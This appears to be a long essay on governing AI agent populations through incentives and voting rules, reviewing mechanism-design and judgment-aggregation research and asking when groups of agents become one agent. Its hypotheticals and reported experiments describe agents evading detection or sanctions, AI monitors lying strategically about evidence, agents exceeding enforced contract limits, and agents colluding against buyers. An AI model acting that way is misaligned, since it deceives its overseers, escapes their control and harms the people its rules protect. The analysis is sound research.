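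Without an incentive, this agent splits its time evenly, and moving x hours from testing to writing costs it x². If the firm pays it p for each hour's worth of repairs, it gains px − x² by moving x hours, so it does best by moving x = p/2 hours. The firm's benefit is then (5 + x)(5 − x), or 25 − p²/4.

| Payment per hour of repairs | Hours writing | Hours testing | Firm's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
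| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The more the firm pays, the more repairs the agent produces and the worse off the firm is, even before counting the payments. To explain why so many employees get fixed wages, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure output well and the worker responds strongly to incentives. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and factory workers paid by the piece may ruin the machines. Incentives for one part of a job should therefore be weaker when other parts are harder to measure.

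Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the same lesson for self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but letting other drivers in is hard to reward, so the designer may have to reward speed less strongly than they could.

A fixed wage is best in the software example only because the agent tests its work without being paid to. An agent with no preference of its own would follow any payment, however small, and spend all ten hours writing. With no payment, it might do anything. The designer therefore relies on the agent's own dispositions for good work on the part it can't measure, and governing by incentives was meant to avoid that reliance.

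To reduce the problem, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, or restricting what workers may do instead of paying them to do the right thing. The firm could use one agent to write repairs and another to test them, but somebody would still have to judge the tests. Another remedy is to give the agent a stake in everything its owner cares about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system that labels photographs for a social network might also be rewarded for the network's growth and penalised for bad publicity. An offensive label would then count against the system even if nobody had thought to forbid it. But this only covers harms that eventually affect the owner.

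### When leaving pays

An agent restrained only by incentives follows the rules only as long as it gains more by following them than by breaking them. Agent A gains 2 by winning the machine hour at a price of 8, but it would gain 10 if it could run the same job undetected on a stolen machine. The designer can add locks and penalties, but a more capable agent will probably find more ways to avoid detection. It might also gain control of the rules.

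The comparison with human societies is weakest here because people are roughly equal in strength, and almost nobody can manage for long without other people. David Hume argued in 1751 that if we lived among rational creatures too weak to resist us, we would be obliged to treat them gently out of humanity, but not bound by justice in how we treated them. If rules bind only those who need each other's cooperation, they may not bind an AI agent that doesn't need ours.

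An agent with decent values would leave the stolen machine alone even if nobody was watching. But training doesn't guarantee such values either, so this strictest standard is hard to meet by any method. Incentives secure alignment only as long as the agent can't do better elsewhere, and the designer has to keep checking that it can't.

### Can limits make up for bad values?

Bergemann and colleagues work out how far a rule can compensate for preferences that are bad or unknown. Take again the agent that overspends on parts for repair jobs, where the right amount can be anything up to £1,000 and the designer can set only a spending limit. The designer now knows the average by which agents from a certain training method overspend, b̄, and the variance, σ², but not what a particular agent will do. With money in thousands of pounds, the best limit is

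limit = 1 − √(b̄² + σ²)

as long as no agent overspends by more than this limit. Asking the agents how much they overspend doesn't help, because they would all give whichever answer earned the highest limit.

If every agent overspends by £250, the best limit is £750. If half overspend by £50 and half by £350, they overspend by only £200 on average, but the best limit is still £750 because the designer has to allow for uncertainty about how much each agent will overspend. So better preferences and better knowledge of those preferences can substitute for each other in setting the limit.

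They are not substitutes in value. The next table shows the designer's average loss under the best limit. The loss is the squared difference between the amount spent and the right amount, with both amounts in hundreds of pounds. In the last two columns, half the agents overspend by £100 less than the average and half by £100 more.

| Average overspend | All agents alike | Agents differ, one limit for all | Agents differ, a separate limit for each |
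|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 0.87 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| £300 | 5.40 | 5.49 | 5.20 |
| £400 | 7.47 | 7.26 | 6.87 |

A training method that makes all agents alike reduces the loss by about 0.7 when they overspend by £100 on average, but by only 0.1 when they overspend by £300. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, for symmetric distributions, better average alignment always makes predictability more valuable. A better-aligned agent gets a looser limit, so its own preferences affect the outcome more and the designer gains more from predicting them. Without a limit, better average alignment would not change the value of predictability, or vice versa. When agents overspend by £400 on average, making them alike increases the loss, because when agents differ, the limit restrains the worst ones while the better ones use their freedom well.

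Bergemann and colleagues call this predictability "interpretability", but the result compares training methods that differ in how alike they make the agents. Interpretability researchers usually try to find out what a particular model is aiming for. The last column shows what a designer could achieve by doing this for every agent and setting each its own limit. The same formulas then give the opposite pattern, with inspection helping more when the agents' aims are worse. It reduces the loss by less than 0.1 when agents overspend by £100 on average, and by almost 0.4 when they overspend by £400.

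On either reading, the rule is a poor replacement for work on the agents' values. If agents overspend by £300, the loss is 9 without a limit and 5.40 with the best limit. Training that cut the overspending to £100 would reduce the loss to 1 without a limit and 0.87 with one. A reward that exactly cancels an agent's bias would do better than a limit, but somebody has to find out what the bias is first, which is also work on the agents' values.

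The rule changes which kind of training is worth using. In one of the paper's examples, a designer who can set a limit chooses a method that makes agents better on average but less predictable than the method chosen without a limit would.

### Agents disposed to cooperate

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, conclude that designers must build agents that care about others. They describe an agent that maximises

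uᵢ + λW

where uᵢ is its own payoff, W is the total for everyone, and λ measures how much it cares about the total. In the earlier example of the two sellers, cheating alone gains a seller 4 and reduces the total from 20 to 17, so a seller with a λ of more than 4/3 won't do it, and no sanction is needed. Caring about the total doesn't solve everything, though. A seller that expects its rival to cheat will cheat too, however large its λ, because the total is 18 if both cheat and only 17 if one does. (Huang and colleagues leave such games out by considering only those where cooperation always raises the total.)

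Huang and colleagues' main theorem is that no mechanism can achieve the best outcome among selfish agents if contracts can't distinguish the relevant circumstances. This result is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that in some circumstances no available mechanism makes the best outcome an equilibrium, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. They accept that the assumption fails if contracts cover everything, or if the designer can make unlimited payments for the right outcome.

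The experiments are more informative. In one set, two agents worked on a joint task, and each chose whether to contribute and whether to put in high or low effort. They could make a contract about contributing, but effort was hidden. The table gives the average score of five models. A score of 100 means that they always reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Contract without enforcement | Enforced contract |
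|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| None | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Maximise the group's total | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Under the enforced contract, selfish agents contributed 82 per cent of the time but often made little effort, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict. When there was no hidden effort, the gap between selfish and cooperative agents under the enforced contract was only 16 points, which could be due to chance. In a second set of experiments, where agents shared a fishing pond, selfish agents still tried to take more than the contract allowed in 28 per cent of rounds, although a program stopped them. The agents renegotiated in only 12 per cent of the rounds in which their contract was provably inefficient.

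The bottom row of the table proves little, because the experimenters told the agents to maximise the quantity being measured. Those scores mostly show that models follow instructions. In the middle row, agents without instructions did about equally well whether or not anyone enforced the contract. They seem to have kept the agreement because they had made it, and this disposition had a larger effect here than enforcement had on selfish agents.

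Such dispositions may not last. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas, and notes that cooperative training helps only when developers and users choose it. A firm that wants the best deal may not choose an agent that gives away some of its gains. *CoopEval* (2026), which draws on the same experiments, adds that cooperative prompts and training may not withstand real incentives as models become more capable. It instead tests mechanisms that make cooperation serve each agent's own interests, and some of these work well without changing the agents' values. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation rose from 19 to 85 per cent once agents could cut their links to those who didn't cooperate.

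Cooperative agents also need protection. In the fishing experiments, a single selfish agent could make the whole group collapse. But Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, found that one cooperative agent could spread cooperation to untrained agents just by talking to them, though a harmful agent might be equally persuasive. Agents that care about each other also don't necessarily care about anyone else. Two sellers' agents with a high λ would have reason to keep prices up at the buyers' expense.

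### Testing the model in its institution

If an agent's conduct depends on both its dispositions and the rules it operates under, testing either alone can mislead. A 2026 position paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, proposes evaluating the "model-in-institution", because individually aligned agents can still do harm together. The evaluation would vary the models, the mix of agents, the resources they share and how the rules are enforced. It would also test whether agents can understand a sanction, whether the sanction is proportionate, and whether a group can recover after imposing it.

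Such tests could also show why agents cooperate. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) distinguishes cooperating for one's own ends from cooperating out of concern for others, and recommends situations in which the two motives would lead to different behaviour. For example, an experimenter could let an agent give up a little to help another when nobody will ever know or return the favour. An agent that helps only for its own gain will stop helping, and a designer would expect it to leave the game when it can gain by leaving.

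Huang and colleagues' results show that a contract's effect can depend on the model. When told to maximise their own payoffs without a contract, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini both scored 0. With an unenforced contract, GPT-5.4 still scored 0, but GPT-5.4 mini scored 52. With an enforced contract, GPT-5.4 scored 42 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 38. A designer who had tested only the smaller model might have decided that enforcement was unnecessary.

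## Why might incentive-compatible rules prevent a group agent?

A group agent acts on its own judgments, so those judgments must be consistent. If a group holds both that a seller cheated and that the seller did nothing wrong, nobody can say whether the group will fine the seller. Consistency is hard to achieve by voting, and harder still if the rules must also make honest voting each member's best choice. This gives a designer some reason to hope that rules that make agents honest also stop a population from becoming a group agent.

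### Consistent members, inconsistent group

Suppose selling agents must not exchange price plans while an auction is open, and three monitoring agents have to decide whether a seller broke this rule. Let p be the claim that the seller exchanged price plans with a rival, and q the claim that an auction was open at the time. The seller broke the rule if both are true.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
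| Monitor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Monitor 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each monitor's views are consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, trace the example to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who described three judges deciding whether there was a binding contract and whether the defendant broke it. Endriss and colleagues point out that software agents face the same problem, because they may have different information or reasoning abilities but still have to agree on a joint course of action.

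Other voting rules have the same problem. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no rule always produces complete and consistent group judgments if it allows members any consistent views, counts all members equally, and decides every proposition in the same way, based only on the votes on that proposition. According to a review of *Group Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, List and Pettit require a group agent to be collectively rational, meaning both complete and consistent in its judgments, whatever consistent views its members hold. A group that is consistent only when its members agree could stop functioning as an agent once they seriously disagree.

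### The repair and its price

The monitors can avoid the contradiction through premise-based voting, in which they vote only on p and q and derive the verdict from the results. The group then accepts both claims and fines the seller, although two of the three monitors think the seller is innocent. If the rule had three conditions and each monitor doubted a different one, the group would fine a seller that every monitor thought innocent. This is why some philosophers believe that groups can have minds of their own. As the philosopher Moen summarises the argument, we can't attribute such judgments to the members, so we must attribute them to the group.

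But premise-based voting gives monitors a reason to lie about the evidence to get the verdict they think is right. Monitor 2 thinks that no auction was open, so it believes the seller is innocent. If it votes honestly, the group fines the seller. If it falsely denies p, p loses by two votes to one and the seller is not fined. Monitor 3, which also thinks the seller is innocent, could get the same result by falsely denying q.

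The group could instead vote only on whether the seller broke the rule. The seller then goes free, and no monitor can get a verdict it prefers by lying. But the group has no finding about p or q, so if another rule forbids exchanging price plans at any time, the monitors have to start again.

### What honesty rules out

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) proved that if members may hold any consistent views, a voting rule gives them no opportunity to manipulate the result by lying if and only if it is independent and monotonic. A rule is independent if the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' votes on that proposition. It is monotonic if extra support for a proposition never turns the group from accepting it to rejecting it.

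If the verdict on "p and q" depends on the votes on p, a monitor can sometimes change that verdict by lying about p. If extra votes for a proposition can cause it to be rejected, a monitor that believes the proposition can sometimes get it accepted by voting against it. When a rule allows neither effect, a vote on a proposition affects only the verdict on that proposition, and an honest vote can't move that verdict away from what the monitor believes.

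Whether members want to use an opportunity to manipulate the group's judgments depends on their preferences. An agent might accept a claim and still not want the group to accept it. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming, but would pay higher taxes if the group accepted this. They therefore assume that members want the group's judgments to be close to their own. If one set of group judgments agrees with a member wherever a second set does, the member likes the first at least as much as the second. Under this assumption, a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it is independent and monotonic.

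Majority voting on every proposition has both properties but can be inconsistent. Suppose a consistent rule with both properties let any two monitors get any proposition accepted. In the table, monitors 1 and 2 get p accepted, and monitors 1 and 3 get q accepted. The group must then also accept "p and q", which only monitor 1 supports. By independence, monitor 1's support alone is always enough for "p and q". It must be enough for p as well, because the group can't accept "p and q" while rejecting p. By the same reasoning, monitor 2's support alone is enough for q. But if only monitor 1 accepts p and only monitor 2 accepts q, the group has to accept "p and q", which nobody believes. By monotonicity, it would then accept "p and q" whatever the monitors said.

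In general, if two sets of agents can each get a proposition accepted, the agents who belong to both sets must be able to do so without the others. Apart from rules that fix some verdict in advance, the only rules that meet this condition have a fixed core of agents. The group accepts a proposition if everyone in the core accepts it, and otherwise rejects it. If the core has one member, that member is a dictator, and if it includes everyone, every agent has a veto.

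A group in which everyone has a veto is consistent, but it rarely accepts anything. Suppose each monitor recognises a true claim 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Ten monitors will then all accept a true claim only 35 per cent of the time, and a hundred will do so about once in 38,000 cases.

Even vetoes fail if the members also vote on how the questions are connected. In Dietrich and List's main example, a university committee votes on whether a candidate teaches well, whether she is good at research, whether she deserves tenure, and whether she deserves tenure exactly when she is good at both. They prove that if no verdict is fixed in advance, only a dictatorship is both strategy-proof and collectively rational here. With vetoes, the committee could decide that she doesn't teach well, that she doesn't deserve tenure, and that the connecting rule is false. These verdicts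 are inconsistent, because a poor teacher who doesn't deserve tenure fits the connecting rule. The proof treats the connecting rule as a claim about this candidate only. Dietrich and List note that the impossibility no longer holds for such questions if the connecting rule is also a claim about what would follow if the facts were different.

### From verdicts to numbers

Agents also have to agree on quantities, such as how much computing power they will need. Taking the median works well when they only have to settle on a single number. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that about 800 people had guessed the weight of an ox at a fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. A participant who thought the ox was heavier than the median couldn't raise the median by exaggerating, because their guess was already above it. Any exaggeration would have changed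 the average.

Problems return when several numbers are connected. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output:

| | Output per worker (€) | Workers (millions) | Total output (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 | 3,393 |
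| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 | 3,016 |

Each expert's total is the product of the other two figures. The medians multiply to 2,756 instead of 2,900, and the averages multiply to 3,090 instead of 3,016.

The panel could multiply the medians of the first two columns. Its estimate of total output would then be €2,756 billion, which expert 2 thinks is far too low. By claiming that output per worker is €116,000, expert 2 can raise the panel's median for output per worker to that figure and the total to €3,016 billion. This brings the total closer to what expert 2 believes, but moves the panel's figure for output per worker further from what expert 2 believes it to be.

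Dietrich and List's 2026 theorem covers both numbers and yes-or-no questions. It applies whenever some set of three or more answers is inconsistent but would become consistent if any one of them were dropped, as with "yes" to p, "yes" to q and "no" to "p and q". Then no rule can prevent manipulation if it always gives consistent results, allows members any consistent views, treats members equally and is neutral between any two sets of judgments that divide the group. The neutrality condition excludes vetoes, because a veto lets one "no" defeat any number of "yes" votes without giving a "yes" the same power.

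Large groups may contradict themselves less often. Dietrich and List show that if members judge independently and are reliable enough on every question, the median answers converge on the truth as the group grows, and contradictions become rare because the truth is consistent. Suppose p and q are both true, and each monitor makes independent mistakes about them. If monitors are right about each claim 80 per cent of the time, 64 per cent of them accept "p and q", and a large group gets all three answers right. If they are right 65 per cent of the time, only 42 per cent accept "p and q", and a large group almost always contradicts itself.

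Dietrich and List call the assumptions behind this result very unrealistic, because people share evidence and influence one another. Copies of the same AI model are even less independent. If they all make the same mistakes, the group will be consistent but wrong.

### Does this prevent a group agent?

A designer hoping to avoid a group agent could argue that a population governed by strategy-proof rules can't become one. On this argument, a group agent needs consistent judgments on connected questions, which strategy-proof voting can't guarantee without a dictator or vetoes.

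The theorems are too weak to support this argument. They show only that no acceptable strategy-proof rule produces consistent judgments for every possible pattern of disagreement. A designer who wants to prevent a group agent needs to know that consistent group judgments won't arise.

Group agents will often arise even under incentive-compatible rules. Suppose the members can be lined up so that, for each claim, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. Majority voting is then consistent and strategy-proof. For example, if monitor 3 rejected all three claims, the majority's view would match monitor 2's. Copies of one model that differ only in how suspicious they are could easily line up like this.

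A group can also leave some questions open. If nine monitors need seven votes to accept a claim and seven to reject it, the group's judgments on p, q and "p and q" can't contradict one another, and the monitors have no reason to lie. When neither side gets seven votes, the group has no view. That may not be much of an obstacle to agency, since a firm can act without having an opinion on everything.

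A dictatorship, in which one agent makes all the judgments and a thousand others act on them, may not create a new group mind, because the judgments belong to one member. But anyone who fears a powerful collective agent should also fear a single agent with a thousand helpers.

The theorems also depend on what the members want and on the tools a designer may use. They cover voting without payments, and payments can make honesty worthwhile where a voting rule alone can't. If monitor 2 lies about p, the group agrees with it about the fine but no longer about p. If it cares more about the finding on p than about the fine, it has no reason to lie, and if it cares equally about all three judgments, it is indifferent. Dietrich and List (2007) prove that premise-based voting is strategy-proof for members who care only about the group's reasons. AI monitors might be like this if their developers trained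 them to get each finding right, whatever verdict followed. The group could then be honest, consistent and capable of reaching conclusions that most of its members reject.

If the monitors care only about the verdict, monitors 2 and 3 do best by denying both p and q. The group then acquits the seller, as it would if it had voted only on the verdict. Its judgments are consistent, but it records that the seller exchanged no price plans, although two of the three monitors think it did. If the rule had a further condition that all three monitors believed was met, they could deny that too. Some philosophers conclude that such a group isn't really an agent, because its judgments reflect what its members want instead of the evidence.

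I think that conclusion is too strong, since an agent with some badly formed beliefs is still an agent. Even if it is right, it counts against the designer's hope of avoiding a group agent, because incentive-compatible rules are supposed to prevent the strategic lying that weakens the case for calling the group an agent.

### Incentive compatibility as an aim for group agents

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit treat incentive compatibility as something a well-functioning group agent needs, along with reliable information and respect for its members' freedom, rather than as an obstacle to group agency. Since members often pursue their own advantage, a group agent has to be organised so that their strategies don't undermine it.

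List and Pettit suggest two ways to do this. One is to take the members' preferences as given and choose a procedure that suits them. Premise-based voting suits members who care about the reasons, and voting on the conclusion suits those who care about the outcome. The other is to change what members care about, for example by building a culture in which people approve of honest votes and disapprove of strategic ones. They admit that this is difficult, because people may not know whether a colleague voted honestly and may not mind a lie that gets them the result they wanted.

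AI agents' preferences may be easier to change, because developers can train the agents and compare their votes with their private answers to the same questions. A designer who succeeded would remove one of the main weaknesses of a group agent.

A group agent can also function despite some manipulation. Members can manipulate the procedures of courts, companies and parliaments, yet most of these bodies still act on fairly consistent judgments. Dietrich and List (2026) note that whether members use an opportunity to manipulate depends on how much they know about the others' views and whether they care about being truthful. Endriss and colleagues proved that determining whether a member can successfully manipulate premise-based voting is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every large case. They warn against relying on this difficulty, since the cases that arise in practice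 may be easy. Monitor 2's lie, for instance, takes hardly any calculation. When language models took part in matching markets, they often found simple lies that helped them but were much worse at finding complicated ones, so a group of such agents might be fairly safe from manipulation on complicated questions but vulnerable on simple ones.

### Separate aims

Markets offer a better reason for hope, because agents in a market don't have to agree on anything beyond their trades. Suppose agent A expects the price of machine hours to rise next week and agent B expects it to fall, so A buys ten hours from B at today's price. They trade because their forecasts differ, and nobody has to settle which one is right. The three monitors, by contrast, must reach a common verdict, because the group either fines the seller or doesn't.

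The traders don't need a common aim either. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that, for List and Pettit, a group agent typically begins with a joint intention to form a group around a shared goal. Its members then authorise the group to act for them or knowingly work towards its ends. Agents that buy and sell machine hours do neither. A's goal is to finish its principal's job, B's is to earn money for its own principal, and either could get a different task without any change to the rules. An observer looking for the group's beliefs and goals might find only those of A and B.

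Unlike the voting theorems, this argument explains why agents may have no shared view or aim that could make up a group mind. It doesn't require the rules to be strategy-proof, since a market in which everyone bluffs may also lack a shared view or aim. The protection against a group agent therefore comes from letting agents decide separately rather than from making them honest.

Separate aims do not by themselves prevent a group agent, however, because List allows for deep conflict inside one. A firm's departments may fight over every budget while the firm pursues a consistent strategy. The traders differ from these departments because they also keep no common record of what is true and have no procedure for acting on one.

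A simple market needs to establish little more than who bid, who paid and who received the goods. Most proposals for governing AI agents would add a record of how the agents behaved. Confiscating deposits, giving credits for adequate reviews and imposing sanctions for breaking a manifest all require findings about that behavior, and somebody has to make those findings and keep them consistent. If a group of AI monitors does so, the monitors are more likely to be a group agent than the traders they watch.

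A designer could reduce this risk by giving the monitors fewer connected questions. If the rule banned all exchanges of price plans, whether or not an auction was open, the monitors would only have to vote on p. Majority voting would then be strategy-proof and could not produce a contradiction, and the group would need no view about anything else. But this rule would also punish sellers for harmless exchanges, and adding exceptions for these would give the monitors connected questions again.

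## How can incentive-compatible rules produce a group agent?

Machine-learning researchers have been building single agents out of markets since the 1980s. In these systems, many small programs bid for the right to act. Each program seeks only its own profit, but their actions can add up to a well-chosen plan. These systems weaken the best reason to expect that a market won't turn into a group agent, which is that traders who decide separately need no shared view or aim.

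### A market that makes plans

In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chang, Kaushik and colleagues take tasks that usually go to one reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. They replace the learner with a society of modules. Each module can perform only one action, and all it learns is how much to bid for the chance to perform it. The modules hold a Vickrey auction in every situation. The winner acts, keeps any reward, and sells the resulting situation to the winner of the next auction. Its gain is

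U = r + γB′ − P

Here r is the reward for its action, B′ is the highest bid in the next auction, and P is the highest rival bid in the current one. The designer sets γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later income count for less.

Suppose a quick module can finish a task immediately and earn 4, while a preparing module earns nothing itself but makes it possible for a finishing module to earn 10. Let γ be 1, and let there be two identical copies of each module. Both finishers bid 10 for the last step, so the winner pays the preparer 10. A preparer's expected gain is therefore 0 + 10, and it bids 10, while the quick modules bid 4. A preparer wins, and the society earns 10 instead of 4, as a single planner would. The preparer's bid requires no information about the finishing step beyond the expected payment.

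The society also responds to changes as a planner would. If the quick way yielded 12, a quick module would win. If the finishers disappeared, a preparer's work would have no resale value, and a quick module would win with its bid of 4. If γ were 0.3, the preparers would bid only 3, and the society would take the immediate reward of 4, as an impatient person would.

Chang and colleagues prove that this works in general. If each module bids the total reward that the society can expect when that module acts now and the best modules act afterwards, no module can gain by changing its bid alone. The rules are incentive-compatible but not strategy-proof, because the value of winning depends on what later bidders will pay. The case for honest bidding is stronger in tasks with a fixed last step. The last auction is an ordinary Vickrey auction, so honest bidding is best there whatever the others do.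 That determines the resale value in the auction before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier auction.

Chang and colleagues write that "the society of agents is itself an agent". They mean this less dramatically than it sounds, since they also call a corporation's unity an illusion and describe a human decision-maker as an abstraction over trillions of cells. But their theorem gives the claim some support, because the modules' bids are the same numbers that an ideal single learner would use to choose its actions. Anyone who counts that learner as an agent needs a reason not to count the society. Dividing the numbers among separate programs isn't a good reason if List is right that an agent can run on any hardware.

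The source of the money may be a better way to distinguish the two cases. Every payment between the modules ultimately comes from the reward for one task, set by one designer. The agents bidding for machine hours spend the money of different principals, who want different things. Prices in that market might direct each machine to its best use without steering the agents through a plan towards any further goal.

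### Why each module has a twin

The identical copies, which Chang and colleagues call clones, solve a problem with Vickrey's price. The winner of an auction pays the second-highest bid, but under the formula above, the previous winner receives the highest bid. A single finisher would face no rival bid, so it could bid 1,000 and pay nothing. The preparer would still receive 1,000, which the designer would have to create.

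Such a "market bubble" can lead the whole society to a worse outcome. Suppose a third kind of module leads to a dead end, where a lone module can earn 1. If the lone module bids 50, which costs it nothing, a module of the third kind can outbid the preparers, and the society earns 1 instead of 10.

The designer could instead pay the seller only the second-highest bid. This prevents the bubble but can price the preparer's work too low. If there is only one finisher, the second-highest bid is 0, so the preparer's work sells for nothing. A quick module then wins with its bid of 4, and the society chooses the worse plan even though every module bid honestly. With two finishers, the highest and second-highest bids are both 10, so the buyer pays what the seller receives and the price is correct.

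Experiments on simple tasks mostly supported the theory. In one, the society had to cross a row of six positions to reach a reward. Societies without clones failed to learn the best route. With clones, a society learned fastest when the second-highest bid set both what the buyer paid and what the seller received. In a harder test, modules that could each rotate or shift an image learned to straighten handwritten digits for a fixed classifier, and their average score was 0.933 out of 1.

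Few human traders face a rival with exactly the same abilities. AI agents are easy to copy, so a designer could supply the competition the theorem requires, unless the copies agreed to keep their bids low.

### Earlier and later economies of agents

The idea goes back to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of 1985. Holland's agents were simple rules that bid to post a message when they recognised a certain situation. The highest bidders posted their messages and paid their bids to the rules that had set up the situation. A rule could therefore prosper without earning a reward directly, if it helped others to earn one. New rules replaced those that went bankrupt.

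However, Holland's system could create money out of nothing, and some rules could profit without helping the system as a whole. Eric Baum tried to close these loopholes in his "Hayek machine", where the right to act is property that its owner sells to the highest bidder. Baum says in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* that the market price of using an agent comes to estimate the future reward from using it. Baum (1999) reports in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* that the machine solved harder block-stacking puzzles than any earlier learning program. Chang and colleagues say they know of no earlier proof that bidding in such systems leads to the best overall plan.

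The Hayek machine was also hard to reproduce. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber built their own version in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. When they gave it five rules known to solve the block puzzles, it built stacks of 30 blocks, but when it had to learn the rules itself, it typically got stuck at five blocks. This may reassure a designer who worries that a market will become a capable planner by accident, since these researchers struggled to build one deliberately.

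Language models seem to make the job easier. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a population of agents that all use the same model with different prompts. As in Baum's machine, agents bid for the right to act, and the winner pays the previous actor. Rich agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves, and corrected versions replace bankrupt ones. On a mathematics test, agents restricted to short outputs improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent in the best run, but the average across runs was 43.9 per cent. The same model working alone without the restriction scored 51.9 per cent.

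Incentive-compatible bidding played no part in this. Each agent is assigned a bid when it enters, set just above its rivals' bids so that it gets at least one turn. The bid never changes, so the agent has no opportunity to lie. In a test on financial questions, the full system averaged 52.5 per cent. Removing the auction reduced the average to 48.0 per cent, and not replacing failed agents with new variants reduced it to 26.0 per cent. The population's skill seems to have come mostly from selection, so a designer can't prevent a coordinated whole just by avoiding clever payment rules.

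*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) calls systems like these "market-based agents", meaning single agents whose decisions come from an internal market. It also proves that an ordinary neural network's computation can be described as a market in which each layer buys the previous layer's output and sells its own. The proof gives all the money to traders that copy the network's layers, so it doesn't show that networks really trade. But since even an ordinary network can be described as a market, such a description is no evidence that a system is many agents instead of one.

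### Testing a group from outside

All these systems were meant to act as one. An observer needs a test to tell whether a group acts as one when nobody intended it to. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a precise test that, like Dennett's, relies on successful prediction.

The observer makes two models of the group, a detailed one that includes every member and its preferences, and a simple one that replaces the members with a single agent. The observer then changes something in the detailed model, such as what some members want, and makes the corresponding change in the simple one. If both models predict the same behaviour after every change of the kind being studied, the group passes the test.

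Testing the models with changes matters because we can explain any single outcome by claiming that the group wanted it. Anything also counts as an agent if we suppose it is indifferent between all outcomes, since whatever it does is then rational. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour varies with its circumstances.

A group can pass the test even if no member has the group's aim. A common kind of learning program has two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts the reward for each action as accurately as it can, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Suppose one action earns a reward 30 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. The critic predicts 0.3 and 0.6, so the actor chooses the second action. If the chances are swapped, the predictions swap too, and the actor chooses the first. The pair behaves like one agent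 that wants the reward, although the critic's only aim is accuracy and the actor's only aim is a high prediction.

A group can also fail the test even if all its members have the same aim. Suppose two agents each get 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B and 0 if they choose differently. They might both choose A, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent choosing for both would always take B. Jørgensen and colleagues note that the pair would pass if each agent assumed that the other would adapt to its choice. So whether a group counts as an agent depends on how its members reason as well as on what they want.

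### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues applied their test to a simulation of 1,000 citizens in five countries, where each country's citizens vote on how much it pollutes. A citizen benefits from some pollution at home, presumably because it comes with useful production, but is harmed by too much of it and by the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would then pollute. They also trained a neural network to translate the changes in each country's citizens into a change in a single imaginary agent representing that country. They checked whether these five agents would choose the same pollution levels as the citizens.

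The next table gives the error, summed over the five countries and averaged over 500 new sets of changes. The baseline predicts that pollution stays at its original level (or, under random dictator, at its original average).

| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
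| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Median voting selects the middle vote. Under random dictator, one citizen, drawn by lot, decides for the whole country.

### Why the VCG country acts as one

A simple example is a country with two citizens, ignoring the rest of the world. If pollution is q, the first citizen's utility is 4q − q² and the second's is 8q − q², so the first prefers q = 2 and the second prefers q = 4. The VCG rule maximises the sum, 12q − 2q², so it chooses q = 3. A single agent with utility 12q − 2q² would make the same choice.

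The country's choice still matches the single agent's when preferences change. If a tax reduces the first citizen's utility to 2q − q², the sum becomes 10q − 2q² and the country chooses q = 2.5, as the single agent would after the same change.

The payments give the citizens a reason to report their utilities truthfully. Before the tax, each pays 1, the amount the other loses because of its presence. For example, the second citizen would get 16 at its favourite level but gets only 15 at q = 3, so the first citizen pays the difference. The first citizen gets 3 from this level and is left with 3 − 1 = 2. By claiming that its utility is only −q², it could bring pollution down to its own favourite level of 2. But it would then have to pay 4, which is all that this level is worth to it, so it would be left with 0 instead of 2.

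Now add a third citizen, whose utility is 18q − q² and whose favourite level is therefore 9. The three voting rules respond differently if this citizen's favourite level rises to 12:

| Voting rule | Level chosen at first | Level chosen after the change |
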